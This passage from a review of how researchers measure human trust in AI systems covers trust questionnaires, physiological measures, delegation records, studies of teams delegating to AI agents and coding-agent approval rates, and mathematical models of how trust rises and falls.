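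Other questionnaires divide trust in different ways. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust has 16 items and separates confidence in a machine's performance from confidence in its moral qualities. Ullman and Malle designed it for robots and let respondents mark an item as not applicable, so a medic could rate how capable a triage system is without deciding whether software can be sincere. The Trust of Automated Systems Test has nine items on how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs. Its developers checked how well this two-part structure fitted people's answers and compared the results with existing trust measures. Kohn and colleagues praise both questionnaires for their explicit links to theories of trust, but they classify the nine-item test as a measure of perceived trustworthiness.

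The choice of questionnaire also limits what a trust model can learn. In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) criticise computational models for usually equating trust with reliability. If researchers ask only about reliability, their model cannot detect that a medic distrusts an accurate system because it pursues a goal she does not share.

No single scale for measuring trust in AI has become standard. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* (2025) notes this and combines older questionnaires into a new one, with items on whether AI keeps its promises and cares about people's well-being. These items may capture something about a conversational assistant, but they are harder to interpret for a system that produces a ranked list.

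*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) separates cognitive trust, based on judgements about an AI agent, from emotional trust, based on feelings towards it. People rate the agent on 27 semantic differential items, each time placing it between two opposite descriptions. Reliability was 0.98 for cognitive trust and 0.96 for emotional trust. Values this high often mean that some items are near-duplicates, so a shorter version might work almost as well. Cognitive trust was more strongly related to people's general trust in the agent than emotional trust was.

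*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale for measuring trust in the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers first had GPT-4 simulate answers to eight draft items, then surveyed 1,000 people in the US, 521 of whom had used a language model. The final scale has six items, rated from 1 to 5. Three measure closeness, for example whether someone shares worries about their well-being with a language model. The other three measure what the researchers call reliance, for example whether someone trusts language models more than people. These three items measure reported reliance, not observed behaviour. Reliability was 0.89 for the closeness items and 0.78 for the reliance items.

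The six items fitted a two-factor model very well, but the two factors correlated at 0.94, so they are hard to tell apart. De Duro and colleagues defend the distinction partly by noting that mental flexibility correlated with reliance but not with closeness. That correlation was only 0.07, which is weak support.

Some items are also questionable measures of trust. One is about spending a lot of time improving prompts, which someone might do because they do not trust the first answer. Another combines trust in the results with a wish to make the final decision, and many respondents seem to have reacted only to the part about trust. The researchers removed an item about competence and freedom from hallucinations (invented facts) because it did not belong clearly to either factor, although it would have been among the most relevant to delegation decisions. The questions also concern language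 models in general, so the scale can show who is inclined to trust them but not whether a medic trusts one model more than another.

### How large a change has to be

Any score contains some random error, so a researcher needs to know how much a medic's score must change before it is likely that her trust has changed. The standard error of measurement gives the typical size of the error:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability).

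Suppose the trust scores of a group of medics have a standard deviation of 1.0 on the seven-point scale and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90. The standard error is 1.0 × √0.10, or about 0.32 points. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the smallest change that random error would produce less than 5% of the time is

1.96 × √2 × 0.316 ≈ 0.88 points.

If a medic scores 4.2 before a training exercise and 5.0 afterwards, the 0.8-point rise could be random error. With a reliability of 0.80, the standard error increases to 0.45 and the threshold to about 1.24 points, so even a one-point rise would be inconclusive.

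Averages are more precise than individual scores because individual errors partly cancel out. If 25 medics complete a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.90, there is a less than 5% chance that measurement error alone would shift their average change by more than about 0.18 points. Researchers must also account for real differences in how much each medic's trust changes. The same questionnaire may therefore be precise enough to evaluate a training course but not to decide whether an individual medic needs more training.

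Published reliability figures can make these thresholds look smaller than they are. Cronbach's alpha reflects agreement between items in one sitting and doesn't capture ordinary day-to-day variation. It also tends to be higher when people's scores are spread out. Scharowski and colleagues calculated their 0.94 from ratings of both good and bad systems, which produced a wide spread. In a unit where everyone uses the same system, scores are likely to be closer together and reliability lower. Researchers who want to track individuals should measure the same people twice, over a period when their trust has no reason to change, and calculate reliability from those scores.

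### Physiological measures

Sensors can record a person's responses continuously, without researchers having to ask any questions. They don't measure trust directly, so researchers have to assume a connection between the signal and trust.

Researchers measure skin conductance with electrodes on the hand. Sweat increases conductance, and people sweat more when they are emotionally aroused. Researchers usually assume that working with a trusted system is less stressful, so they interpret lower conductance as more trust. Heart measures rely on the same assumption, since stress tends to raise the heart rate and make the intervals between beats more even. But stress has many causes. A medic under fire will sweat whether or not she trusts the AI system she is using, and pleasant excitement also increases skin conductance.

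Eye trackers record where people look and for how long. If the system displays its ranking in one part of the screen, researchers treat frequent or long looks at that area as a sign that the medic is checking the ranking and trusts the system less. Researchers should count only looks made when trust is relevant, because she may also look at the ranking to see who comes next.

Researchers measure brain activity in two main ways. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging and near-infrared spectroscopy track changes in blood oxygen, which indicate which areas of the brain are more active. EEG studies have found signs of surprise when people watch automation make mistakes. But surprise depends on expectations, so a medic who distrusts a system could be just as surprised when it gets a difficult case right.

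Workload can make gaze and skin conductance give opposite readings of trust. If twenty casualties arrive at once, a medic may have no time to look at the ranking, and her skin conductance may rise. Under the usual assumptions, checking the ranking less indicates more trust, while higher skin conductance indicates less, although her trust may not have changed.

Researchers can separate the effects of workload and trust on a signal by varying workload and the system's accuracy independently. For example, medics could treat five or twenty casualties, with an accurate or an inaccurate system. A signal that changes with the number of casualties but not with accuracy reflects workload. A trust questionnaire after each condition would show whether the signal also changes with reported trust.

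Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a supplement to other measures, particularly in realistic settings where questions would be disruptive. They advise against relying on skin conductance or heart-rate variability as the main measure of trust until there is better evidence. They see brain measures as a tool for studying how trust works rather than for routine use.

### Matching the instrument to the purpose

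| Purpose | Suitable instrument | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Measure trust in machines before people use a system | Six-item scale of propensity to trust machines | Does not measure trust in the particular system |
| Compare two systems after a session | Twelve-item scale, with separate trust and distrust scores | Older wording; retest it after any changes |
| Measure trust several times in a study | Three-item short version | Little room to measure distrust separately |
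| Follow trust from one decision to the next | One trust rating and one self-confidence rating | Reliability is hard to establish; questions may affect later answers |
| Find the moment when trust changes | Up, down or unchanged reports | Gives no overall level |
| Separate doubts about competence from moral doubts | Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | Designed for robots |
| Find out whether users understand a system and think it performs well | Trust of Automated Systems Test | Measures perceived trustworthiness rather than willingness |
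| Survey general attitudes to language models | De Duro and colleagues' six-item scale | Cannot compare models; the two parts overlap heavily |
| Measure willingness to delegate | Direct 0–100 rating for a named decision | People may act differently when the choice is real |
| Observe checking without interrupting | Eye tracking | A busy person may look away without trusting the system |
| Study how trust works in the brain | EEG or blood-oxygen measures | Needs specialist equipment; still exploratory |

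## Recording delegation and comparing it with reported trust

A medic's rating of her own willingness to delegate may not match what she does, so researchers also record whether she hands the decision over to the AI and compare this with the trust she reported. The same handover can count as full delegation on one measure and partial delegation on another.

### Four ways to record delegation

The simplest record is a yes-or-no choice. Before each group of casualties arrives, the medic either lets the system set the order of treatment or sets it herself. Researchers can count these choices easily, but a count doesn't show how close the decision was or whether she watched the system afterwards. They also have to decide what counts as one opportunity to delegate. If she switches the system on in the morning and leaves it on for twenty groups, they could count that as one delegation or twenty.

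In a forced choice between two deciders, the medic cannot keep the task herself. She must choose either between two systems or between a system and a colleague to rank the casualties. This works well for comparisons, but she may prefer one system without trusting either.

A graded measure records how much control a person gives up. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, for example, respondents said how much of a task they wanted an AI to do, from none to all of it. Researchers sometimes discard this detail. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* asked people to rate how likely they were to delegate, from 0 to 100, but counted any rating of 75 or more as delegation, so 74 was treated the same as 10. The paper justified this threshold partly with earlier research in which people trusted machines only when the machines' performance reached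 70% to 80%. But there is little reason for the two thresholds to match, because one measures a machine's performance and the other measures how likely a person thinks she is to delegate.

The most detailed record is a log of handovers, inspections and returns to manual control. It might show that the medic let the system sort the casualties, opened one casualty's readings, moved him from fifth place to first and then went back to sorting by hand. Researchers still have to interpret these events, because the medic could have opened the readings to check the system or to prepare for treatment.

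### Delegation traces

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* proposes a structure for such logs. It represents each task *t* as

*D*ₜ = ⟨*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ⟩,

where the three parts stand for groups of logged events rather than single numbers:

- *s*ₜ is the scope of the handover, meaning how much of the task the person gives the AI and how central that part is to the result;
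- *o*ₜ is oversight after the handover, such as inspecting evidence or revising the AI's work;
- *r*ₜ is recovery, meaning whether the person notices a problem and takes control back, and what happens as a result.

The proposal records time pressure, the AI's perceived competence and the perceived risk separately from delegation, because they can change how much someone delegates but are not part of the delegation.

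A trace of what people delegate adds information that a stated intention lacks. In the paper's experiment, participants chose how they would use the AI on a similar future task, but they delegated nothing and their choice had no effect on the work. The option to use the AI with verification could mean anything from a quick glance to redoing the whole task.

Suppose one medic lets the system rank all twenty casualties but takes back control as soon as it puts a bleeding man last. Another lets it rank only five and never checks the result. The first medic delegates more, but she may supervise better. The proposal is untested, and researchers would need rules for judging, for instance, whether a medic took back control in time.

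### Why the delegation rate can mislead

Over-delegation means handing over a case the person would have handled better, and under-delegation means keeping a case the machine would have handled better. The overall delegation rate can hide both. In this invented example, a person faces 100 cases, and the machine is the better choice in 60 of them.

| | Machine is the better choice | Person is the better choice | Total |
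|---|---|---|---|
| Person delegates | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Person keeps the case | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Thirty cases went to the wrong party, even though the delegation rate of 60% equals the share of cases that suited the machine. The person under-delegated by keeping 15 of the 60 cases that suited the machine (25%), and over-delegated by handing over 15 of the 40 that suited her (37.5%).

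She still has some ability to tell the cases apart. If she had delegated 60% of the cases at random, about 48 would have gone to the wrong party, and if she had delegated everything, 40 would have. Whether that ability is useful depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If each over-delegation does three units of harm and each under-delegation does one, her errors do 15 × 3 + 15 = 60 units of harm. Keeping all 100 cases would do the same amount, so her selective delegation would gain nothing.

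To fill in this table, researchers need to know how the person and the machine would each have handled every case. They can ask the person for an answer before she delegates and run the machine in the background on the cases she keeps for herself.

### Delegation and adoption in a quiz tournament

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded delegation and adoption by the same people. They ran two quiz tournaments, one in person and one online, in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 matches. Before each round, every team picked two of the available AI agents as teammates. The 16 agents in the study ranged from 30% to 80% in accuracy. Players knew the agents only by nicknames, so they had to learn from experience which ones were good.

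Participants had to choose between agents, and their choices roughly followed the agents' performance. The correlation between an agent's popularity and the points it earned was 0.76 in person and 0.57 online. With only eight agents in each tournament, the online result was not statistically significant.

Teams delegated in the part of the game where any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost the team five and barred all its members from answering that question. Before a question, teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. If they left it active, it could answer for the team without anyone checking first. One agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute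 the agent.

Gor and colleagues analysed 387 of these delegation decisions. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted agents up to 30% more on topics where AI did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active, and they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. These gains are estimates, because nobody can know whether a human would have answered a question that an agent had already got wrong.

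Teams did worse on timing, muting at the best moment in only 9% of decisions. They muted too late in 73% (over-delegation) and too early in 18% (under-delegation). The early decisions came 9.8 questions too soon on average. The paper also reports that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early, but this doesn't fit the other figures. The early decisions alone would make the average only about 1.8 questions early (0.18 × 9.8), and the late decisions would reduce that.

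Teams could adopt an AI teammate's answer in bonus questions, which they earned by answering correctly in the first part. The players first agreed on an answer without AI help, then saw each AI teammate's answer, confidence score and explanation, and then gave their final answer. Across 1,440 such decisions, accuracy rose from 42.8% for the initial answers to 81.7% for the final ones. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have given 59.4%, and always picking the better one would have given 77.6%.

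Teams whose first answer was wrong failed to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time, but this rose to 64.5% when one of the two agents repeated the team's wrong answer. Teams whose first answer was right switched to an AI's wrong answer 1.7% of the time, but did so more than 10% of the time when both agents gave the same wrong answer.

To find out what drove adoption, one researcher watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer. Agreement between the agents accounted for 54.8% of decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, explanations for 4.4%, confidence scores for 2.2% and an agent's reputation for 2.0%. Players had good reason to neglect the confidence scores, since decisions based on them were right only 52.3% of the time.

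Teams therefore decided whether to delegate to an agent mainly by its record, and whether to adopt its suggestion mainly by evidence about the question at hand. Muted agents continued to make suggestions on bonus questions, so a team could refuse to let an agent answer alone and still follow its advice.

The error rates may not apply to other kinds of work, because the question writers targeted known weaknesses of AI and each session lasted only about two hours. Gor and colleagues inferred trust from behaviour, so their results don't show whether players who reported more trust in an agent were more likely to leave it active.

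### Whether reported trust predicts delegation

The experiment in *Following Delegation Traces* measured both delegation and reported trust. Its 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, each answered seven questions about videos of everyday activities. After seeing an answer presented as the AI's, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose how they would use the AI on a similar task. The table shows all 392 responses.

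| Trust rating | Reject the AI | Use it with verification | Delegate fully | Share delegating fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 | 12% |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 | 42% |

Trust strongly predicted delegation. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high. That would raise a 10% chance of choosing full delegation to about 62%. Participants nearly always reported high trust when they chose full delegation. But they kept some control in 79.3% of the cases where they rated their trust at 3 or 4, so high trust was a poor sign that they would delegate fully.

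Participants also delegated more as the session went on, although their trust did not rise to match. They may have become more comfortable with the AI or more tired. Because they rated their trust just before choosing how much to delegate, a wish to be consistent could have made the link between trust and delegation look stronger than it is.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found a similar link across a wider range of tasks. Its 289 US respondents each rated nine scenarios from a pool of 45, giving 2,601 ratings of how much of the task they wanted automated, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Each additional point of trust in the AI was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation, after adjustment for factors such as expected savings and previous use of AI for the task. Respondents wanted the most automation for travel (2.40 on average) and the least for mental health and emotional support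 (1.51).

In the survey, which recorded only stated preferences, factors other than trust also influenced how much automation people wanted. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more, while those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted less. Respondents trusted human workers more than AI agents (averages of 3.41 and 3.02 on a five-point scale), yet in 41% of ratings they wanted the AI to do a lot or all of the task.

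*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said about delegation with what they did. The researchers gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes with an AI agent and a task from a hiring test for data scientists. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that did not record who had left.

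Participants first rated how involved they usually stay when they work with AI, on a five-level scale from an autonomous agent to full human involvement. Two researchers later rated participants' involvement in each session on the same scale. The twelve participants with less expertise in data science claimed, on average, 1.08 levels more involvement than the researchers observed. Seven of them overstated their involvement and none understated it. The eight experts were close to accurate, with an average gap of −0.12. Some of the difference may arise because the question was about participants' usual work rather than an unfamiliar test.

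A model that predicted delegation from trust alone would be wrong about at least two participants in the study. The designer with the lowest trust score still gave the work to the agent because she lacked the skills to do it herself. She said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." A data scientist with one of the highest trust scores guided the agent closely because he didn't know the dataset.

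Participants with higher trust scores were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of what they had produced. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had made the serious error of predicting a label from the data used to create that label, and none of them noticed.

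These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 20 participants at one company, and Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses for larger studies. Some of the earlier research they cite identifies trust as a main driver of delegation, while other studies find that reported trust and actual reliance diverge.

### A moral decision with real donations

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested delegation in a decision without a right answer. Participants chose between donating $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could decide themselves or delegate the choice. Half could delegate to an AI and half to another participant. The researchers gave no details about how either would decide, and participants who delegated never learned the outcome.

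In the first experiment, with 800 participants, mainly students, 17% delegated when the other decider was an AI and 6.75% when it was a human. In the second, with more than 4,800 people sampled from the German and US populations, the rates were 27.8% and 18.32%. Most people kept the decision in every condition, but more delegated to an AI than to a human. By contrast, in earlier research, often based on hypothetical cases, people objected to machines making moral decisions.

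The second experiment also compared real decisions with hypothetical ones. In the real version, the researchers paid out one donation in ten.

| Available delegate | Delegated when the donation was hypothetical | Delegated when the donation was real |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.92% | 29.74% |
| Another participant | 20.67% | 15.93% |

The AI led by about 5 percentage points in the hypothetical version and 14 in the real one. A study based only on hypothetical choices would have correctly found the AI ahead but greatly underestimated its lead.

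The results also raise the possibility that delegation affects trust. After the decision, participants rated the AI's ability to make such choices on a five-point scale. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a human, it was 2.47 in both versions. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people raise their opinion of the AI to justify giving it responsibility. The effect is small, but it is a reason to measure trust before the choice as well as after it, because trust reported only afterwards may be a justification for delegating rather than its cause.

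### Approval and takeback in software agents

Delegation to software agents has been measured in ordinary work. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an Anthropic study, full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. The rate of interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

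Together, the approval and interruption figures suggest that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for problems. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* supports this reading, reporting that these users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. In a delegation trace, both scope and recovery increase. A researcher who looked only at approvals would conclude that trust increases with experience, while interruptions alone might suggest that it decreases.

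The cause of the gradual rise is less certain. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, attributes it to accumulating trust but adds that some users may simply be adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Following the same users over time would help to separate these explanations. Logs can cover very large groups. In another study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. But to compare such behaviour with reported trust, researchers would also need ratings from the same users.

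Approving an action doesn't prove that someone checked it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most requests are probably routine, so a high approval rate is partly justified. But in a test with 1,053 paid participants, people rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The participants were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with automated checks.

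In August 2026 Anthropic made those automated checks the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Before then, users had to choose to work without manual approval, but now a session can run that way because the user never changed the setting. Logged delegation could rise sharply after the switch even if nobody's trust had changed, so researchers need to record whether the user or the company chose the setting.

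## Modelling trust that grows and falls with experience

Trust ratings and delegation records describe choices that people have already made. To estimate how much a medic trusts a triage system before her next choice, researchers need a rule for how trust changes when the system succeeds or fails. One family of models provides such rules for what Hoff and Bashir call learned trust. These models mainly use the system's record to estimate a level of trust, which researchers can compare with the medic's confidence in doing the task herself.

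### Trust as a time series

Lee and Moray modelled these changes in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992). Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. A regression showed that trust depended on the plant's efficiency (output divided by input) and on whether a fault had occurred. But the regression used only the current trial, so it could not represent a fault that still affected trust several trials later. Lee and Moray therefore developed a second model that includes the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write it as

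*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t*−1) + *A*₁[*P*(*t*) + φ₂*P*(*t*−1)] + *A*₂[*F*(*t*) + φ₃*F*(*t*−1)] + *a*(*t*).

Here *T* is trust, *P* is performance, *F* is the occurrence of a fault and *t* is the trial number. *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and *A*₂ is negative if faults reduce trust. The three φ terms determine how much the previous trial affects current trust, and *a*(*t*) represents random influences.

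Suppose φ₁ is 0.8 and a single fault immediately lowers trust by two points. If nothing else changes and φ₃ is zero, 1.6 points of the loss remain one trial later and 1.28 points after two. The loss takes seven trials to fall below half a point. These numbers are invented, but Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of faults spread over several trials.

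Lee and Moray also proposed that operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. In the simplest form of this rule, an operator delegates when *T* > *SC*, where *T* is trust and *SC* is self-confidence. Unlike trust and risk in Mayer and colleagues' rule, trust and self-confidence can share a rating scale, although researchers still have to assume that a 7 for trust means the same as a 7 for self-confidence. The dissertation's model also includes individual biases, because an operator may prefer manual control even when she trusts the automation slightly more than herself.

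The time-series model has a fixed, linear form, so a fault lowers predicted trust by the same amount on the second trial as on the fiftieth, and a long run of good results can raise the prediction above 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also consider the model hard to apply outside the plant, because researchers would have to redefine performance and faults for each new task.

### Preferences that lag behind beliefs

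Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, modelled trust and self-confidence together. Decision field theory is a psychological theory in which a preference builds up over time as a person's attention shifts between the possible consequences of each option. Gao and Lee extended it from a single decision to a sequence:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*T*(*n*−1) + *s* × *B*ₐ(*n*) + noise

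*SC*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*SC*(*n*−1) + *s* × *B*ₘ(*n*) + noise

preference for the automation = *T*(*n*) − *SC*(*n*).

*B*ₐ is the operator's belief about the automation's capability, *B*ₘ is her belief about her own, and *s* determines how quickly her attitudes follow those beliefs.

The model can therefore represent someone who knows that a system has become worse but still prefers it. Suppose a medic's trust is 0.80, her self-confidence is 0.60 and *s* is 0.2. She then learns that the system's capability has dropped to 0.40. Without noise, her trust falls to 0.720, 0.656, 0.605 and 0.564 over the next four decisions. It stays above her self-confidence until the fourth, so she would keep delegating for a while to a system she believes is worse than herself.

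*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) notes that the model reproduces several nonlinear relationships that experiments have found between trust, self-confidence and reliance. Its inputs are harder to obtain than a list of faults, because researchers need to know how capable both the automation and the operator are. Gao and Lee acknowledged this limitation and said the model needed to be tested on a wider range of data.

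### Inferring trust from interventions

Xu and Dudek (2015) instead treated trust as a hidden quantity. Their Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (*OPTIMo*) infers it from the robot's performance and the human supervisor's behaviour. The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents how uncertain quantities influence one another over time and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives.

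One part of the network predicts the person's next level of trust from her previous level, the robot's current performance and any change in it. Another part gives the probability that she intervenes, which depends on her trust, its latest change and whether the task has just changed. She can also report a change in her trust or give an overall rating. At each moment, the network outputs a probability distribution over her possible levels of trust.

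A simplified example with only two levels shows how an intervention provides evidence. Suppose a medic is equally likely to have high or low trust. She overrides 10% of the system's rankings when her trust is high and 40% when it is low. If she overrides one, the probability that her trust is high falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 20%.

If she lets the ranking stand, it rises only to 60%. An override is more informative here because it is rarer.

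In Xu and Dudek's laboratory simulation, a person supervised a robot through a series of tasks and occasionally took over to help it. The model predicted trust-related behaviour accurately, according to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, but neither the model nor the experiment included risk. Inferring trust from interventions also requires an assumption about why people intervene. If a medic overrides a ranking because a helicopter is about to land, the model may wrongly lower its estimate of her trust.

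### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, based their model on three patterns in earlier experiments: current trust depends on previous trust, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust settles as people gain experience with the same system. The model represents all three with two running totals, α for successes and β for failures.

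The idea comes from a standard way of learning an unknown success rate, θ. A person's beliefs about θ can take the form of a Beta distribution, which gives each possible value a probability density proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The probability of a success is θ, so after observing one, Bayes' rule multiplies this expression by θ. That raises the first exponent by one, which means adding one to α. A failure has probability 1 − θ, so observing one multiplies the expression by 1 − θ and adds one to β. The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β).

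Guo and Yang applied this distribution to trust and let the added amounts differ from one. Each success adds a weight *u* to α, and each failure adds a weight *v* to β. After *m* successes and *k* failures, expected trust is therefore

(α₀ + *mu*) / (α₀ + *mu* + β₀ + *kv*),

where α₀ and β₀ are the starting values. They represent the person's trust before she sees any results. If they are large compared with the weights, her trust changes slowly.

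Suppose two medics start at α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 2, so each has an expected trust of 0.50. They watch the same system produce eight good rankings and two bad ones. The first medic gives every result a weight of one, while the second weights failures three times as heavily.

| | Equal weights | Failures weighted three times |
|---|---|---|
| α after eight successes | 2 + 8 × 1 = 10 | 2 + 8 × 1 = 10 |
| β after two failures | 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 |
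| Expected trust | 10/14 ≈ 0.71 | 10/18 ≈ 0.56 |
| Choice if self-confidence is 0.65 | Delegate | Keep the task |
| Trust after one more failure | 10/15 ≈ 0.67 | 10/21 ≈ 0.48 |
| Long-run trust if the system is right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The last row shows the limit as the number of results grows and the starting values stop mattering. If the system's success rate is *r*, trust approaches *ru* / [*ru* + (1 − *r*)*v*]. More experience at 80% accuracy will therefore never persuade the second medic to delegate. The system would have to be right about 85% of the time before her long-run trust exceeded 0.65. If she is right only 65% of the time, the model correctly predicts that she won't delegate, even though her rankings will be worse than the system's.

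Even a person who weights successes and failures equally reacts more to a failure than to a success once her trust exceeds 0.5. At α = 10 and β = 4, another success would raise the first medic's trust by about 0.02, while another failure would lower it by about 0.05. A sharp drop after an error therefore does not by itself show that someone gives failures extra weight.

The order of the results does not affect the final estimate, so the medics would end at the same values whether the two failures came first or last. In Lee and Moray's time-series model, however, recent faults matter more than earlier ones if φ₁ is between zero and one. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites research in which people gave disproportionate weight to the latest result. The Beta model cannot represent this without modification.

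To fit the model to one person, researchers choose the two starting values and the two weights that best explain that person's early trust ratings. They also use values from earlier participants, which keeps a few unusual ratings from dominating the estimate. Guo and Yang tried this on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. Participants steered the drones and checked their images for threats, but could view only one task at a time. The drones' threat detection was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after every trial, and most gave failures more weight than successes.

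The model received each person's first ten ratings and then one in every ten. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for *OPTIMo*. For this comparison, however, Guo and Yang removed *OPTIMo*'s main advantage, its intervention data.

The model also did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang grouped participants into Bayesian decision-makers (whose trust followed the three patterns), oscillators (whose trust kept fluctuating) and disbelievers (whose trust stayed very low). Oscillators are difficult to model because each new result changes the trust estimate less as α and β grow. An organisation could use a short training session to check whether a medic's trust follows the model before relying on its estimates. Planning algorithms, such as the one in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), depend on trust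 estimates to choose a robot's actions.

### Carrying trust over to another task

A medic who has seen a system rank bleeding casualties may have to decide whether it should also rank those with burns. The models so far have no rule for how her experience of the system on one task affects her trust in it on another. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) studied whether people carry over a single level of trust or separate beliefs about what a robot can do and what it is trying to do.

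The researchers recruited 400 people online and told half that they were working with a robot and half that they were working with another person. In both cases, software controlled a simulated drone. The drone was either good or bad at working in different weather conditions, and either cautious or willing to take risks for a higher reward. Participants first saw it search for targets in five scenarios. Each time, they could let it choose between two locations or give up three points to choose for themselves, and then they saw the result.

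They then made similar choices for mapping and fire-fighting, but without seeing any results. Mapping required the same ability as searching, namely taking photographs in different weather, but involved a trade-off between accuracy and coverage instead of risk and reward. Fire-fighting required a new ability but involved the same kind of risk. If people carry over separate beliefs about the drone's ability and its attitude to risk, their belief about ability should change less when they move to mapping, and their belief about risk should change less when they move to fire-fighting.

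The 200 participants in the robot group showed this pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of the drone's capability differed from their ratings for searching by an average of 0.14 for mapping and 0.17 for fire-fighting. Their ratings of its intention differed by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for fire-fighting. (One sentence in the paper contradicts these averages by stating the opposite for intention.) The differences are statistically significant but small, so people did not keep the two beliefs completely separate. Changes in overall trust did not differ significantly between the two new tasks.

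Beliefs about intention also helped explain delegation. If participants thought the drone took risks, those who preferred the riskier option were more likely to delegate, and those who preferred the safer option were less likely to. A statistical model with capability, intention, the participant's own preference and the remaining part of reported trust fitted the choices much better than one with trust alone. Participants who thought they were working with a person reported more trust than the robot group but did not delegate significantly more often.

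A single trust score therefore loses information that people use when the task changes. Zahedi and colleagues provide a way to keep it. In their later framework, a person considers several possible descriptions, *M*, of what the machine can do and wants. Her trust for a given task increases with the probability that the machine will meet her standard, *C*:

*P*(*C*) = sum over all *M* of *P*(*C* | *M*) × *P*(*M*).

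Suppose a medic thinks there is a 70% chance that a triage system puts survival first and a 30% chance that it tries to save supplies. When supplies are plentiful, she expects it to produce a good ranking with a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so *P*(*C*) is 0.87. When supplies are scarce, she lowers the 0.8 to 0.3, and *P*(*C*) falls to 0.72 even though her beliefs about the system's priorities have not changed. The practical difficulty is that researchers must decide which descriptions of the system to include and find out how likely she considers each one.

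### How people update their beliefs across tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared people's actual belief updating with the Beta rule. 240 US adults each worked on three tasks with the same simulated AI. It was right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about images. Participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order, for a total of 7,200 trials.

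On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and their own answer if they had given one. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time, and rated their confidence in themselves on the same scale.

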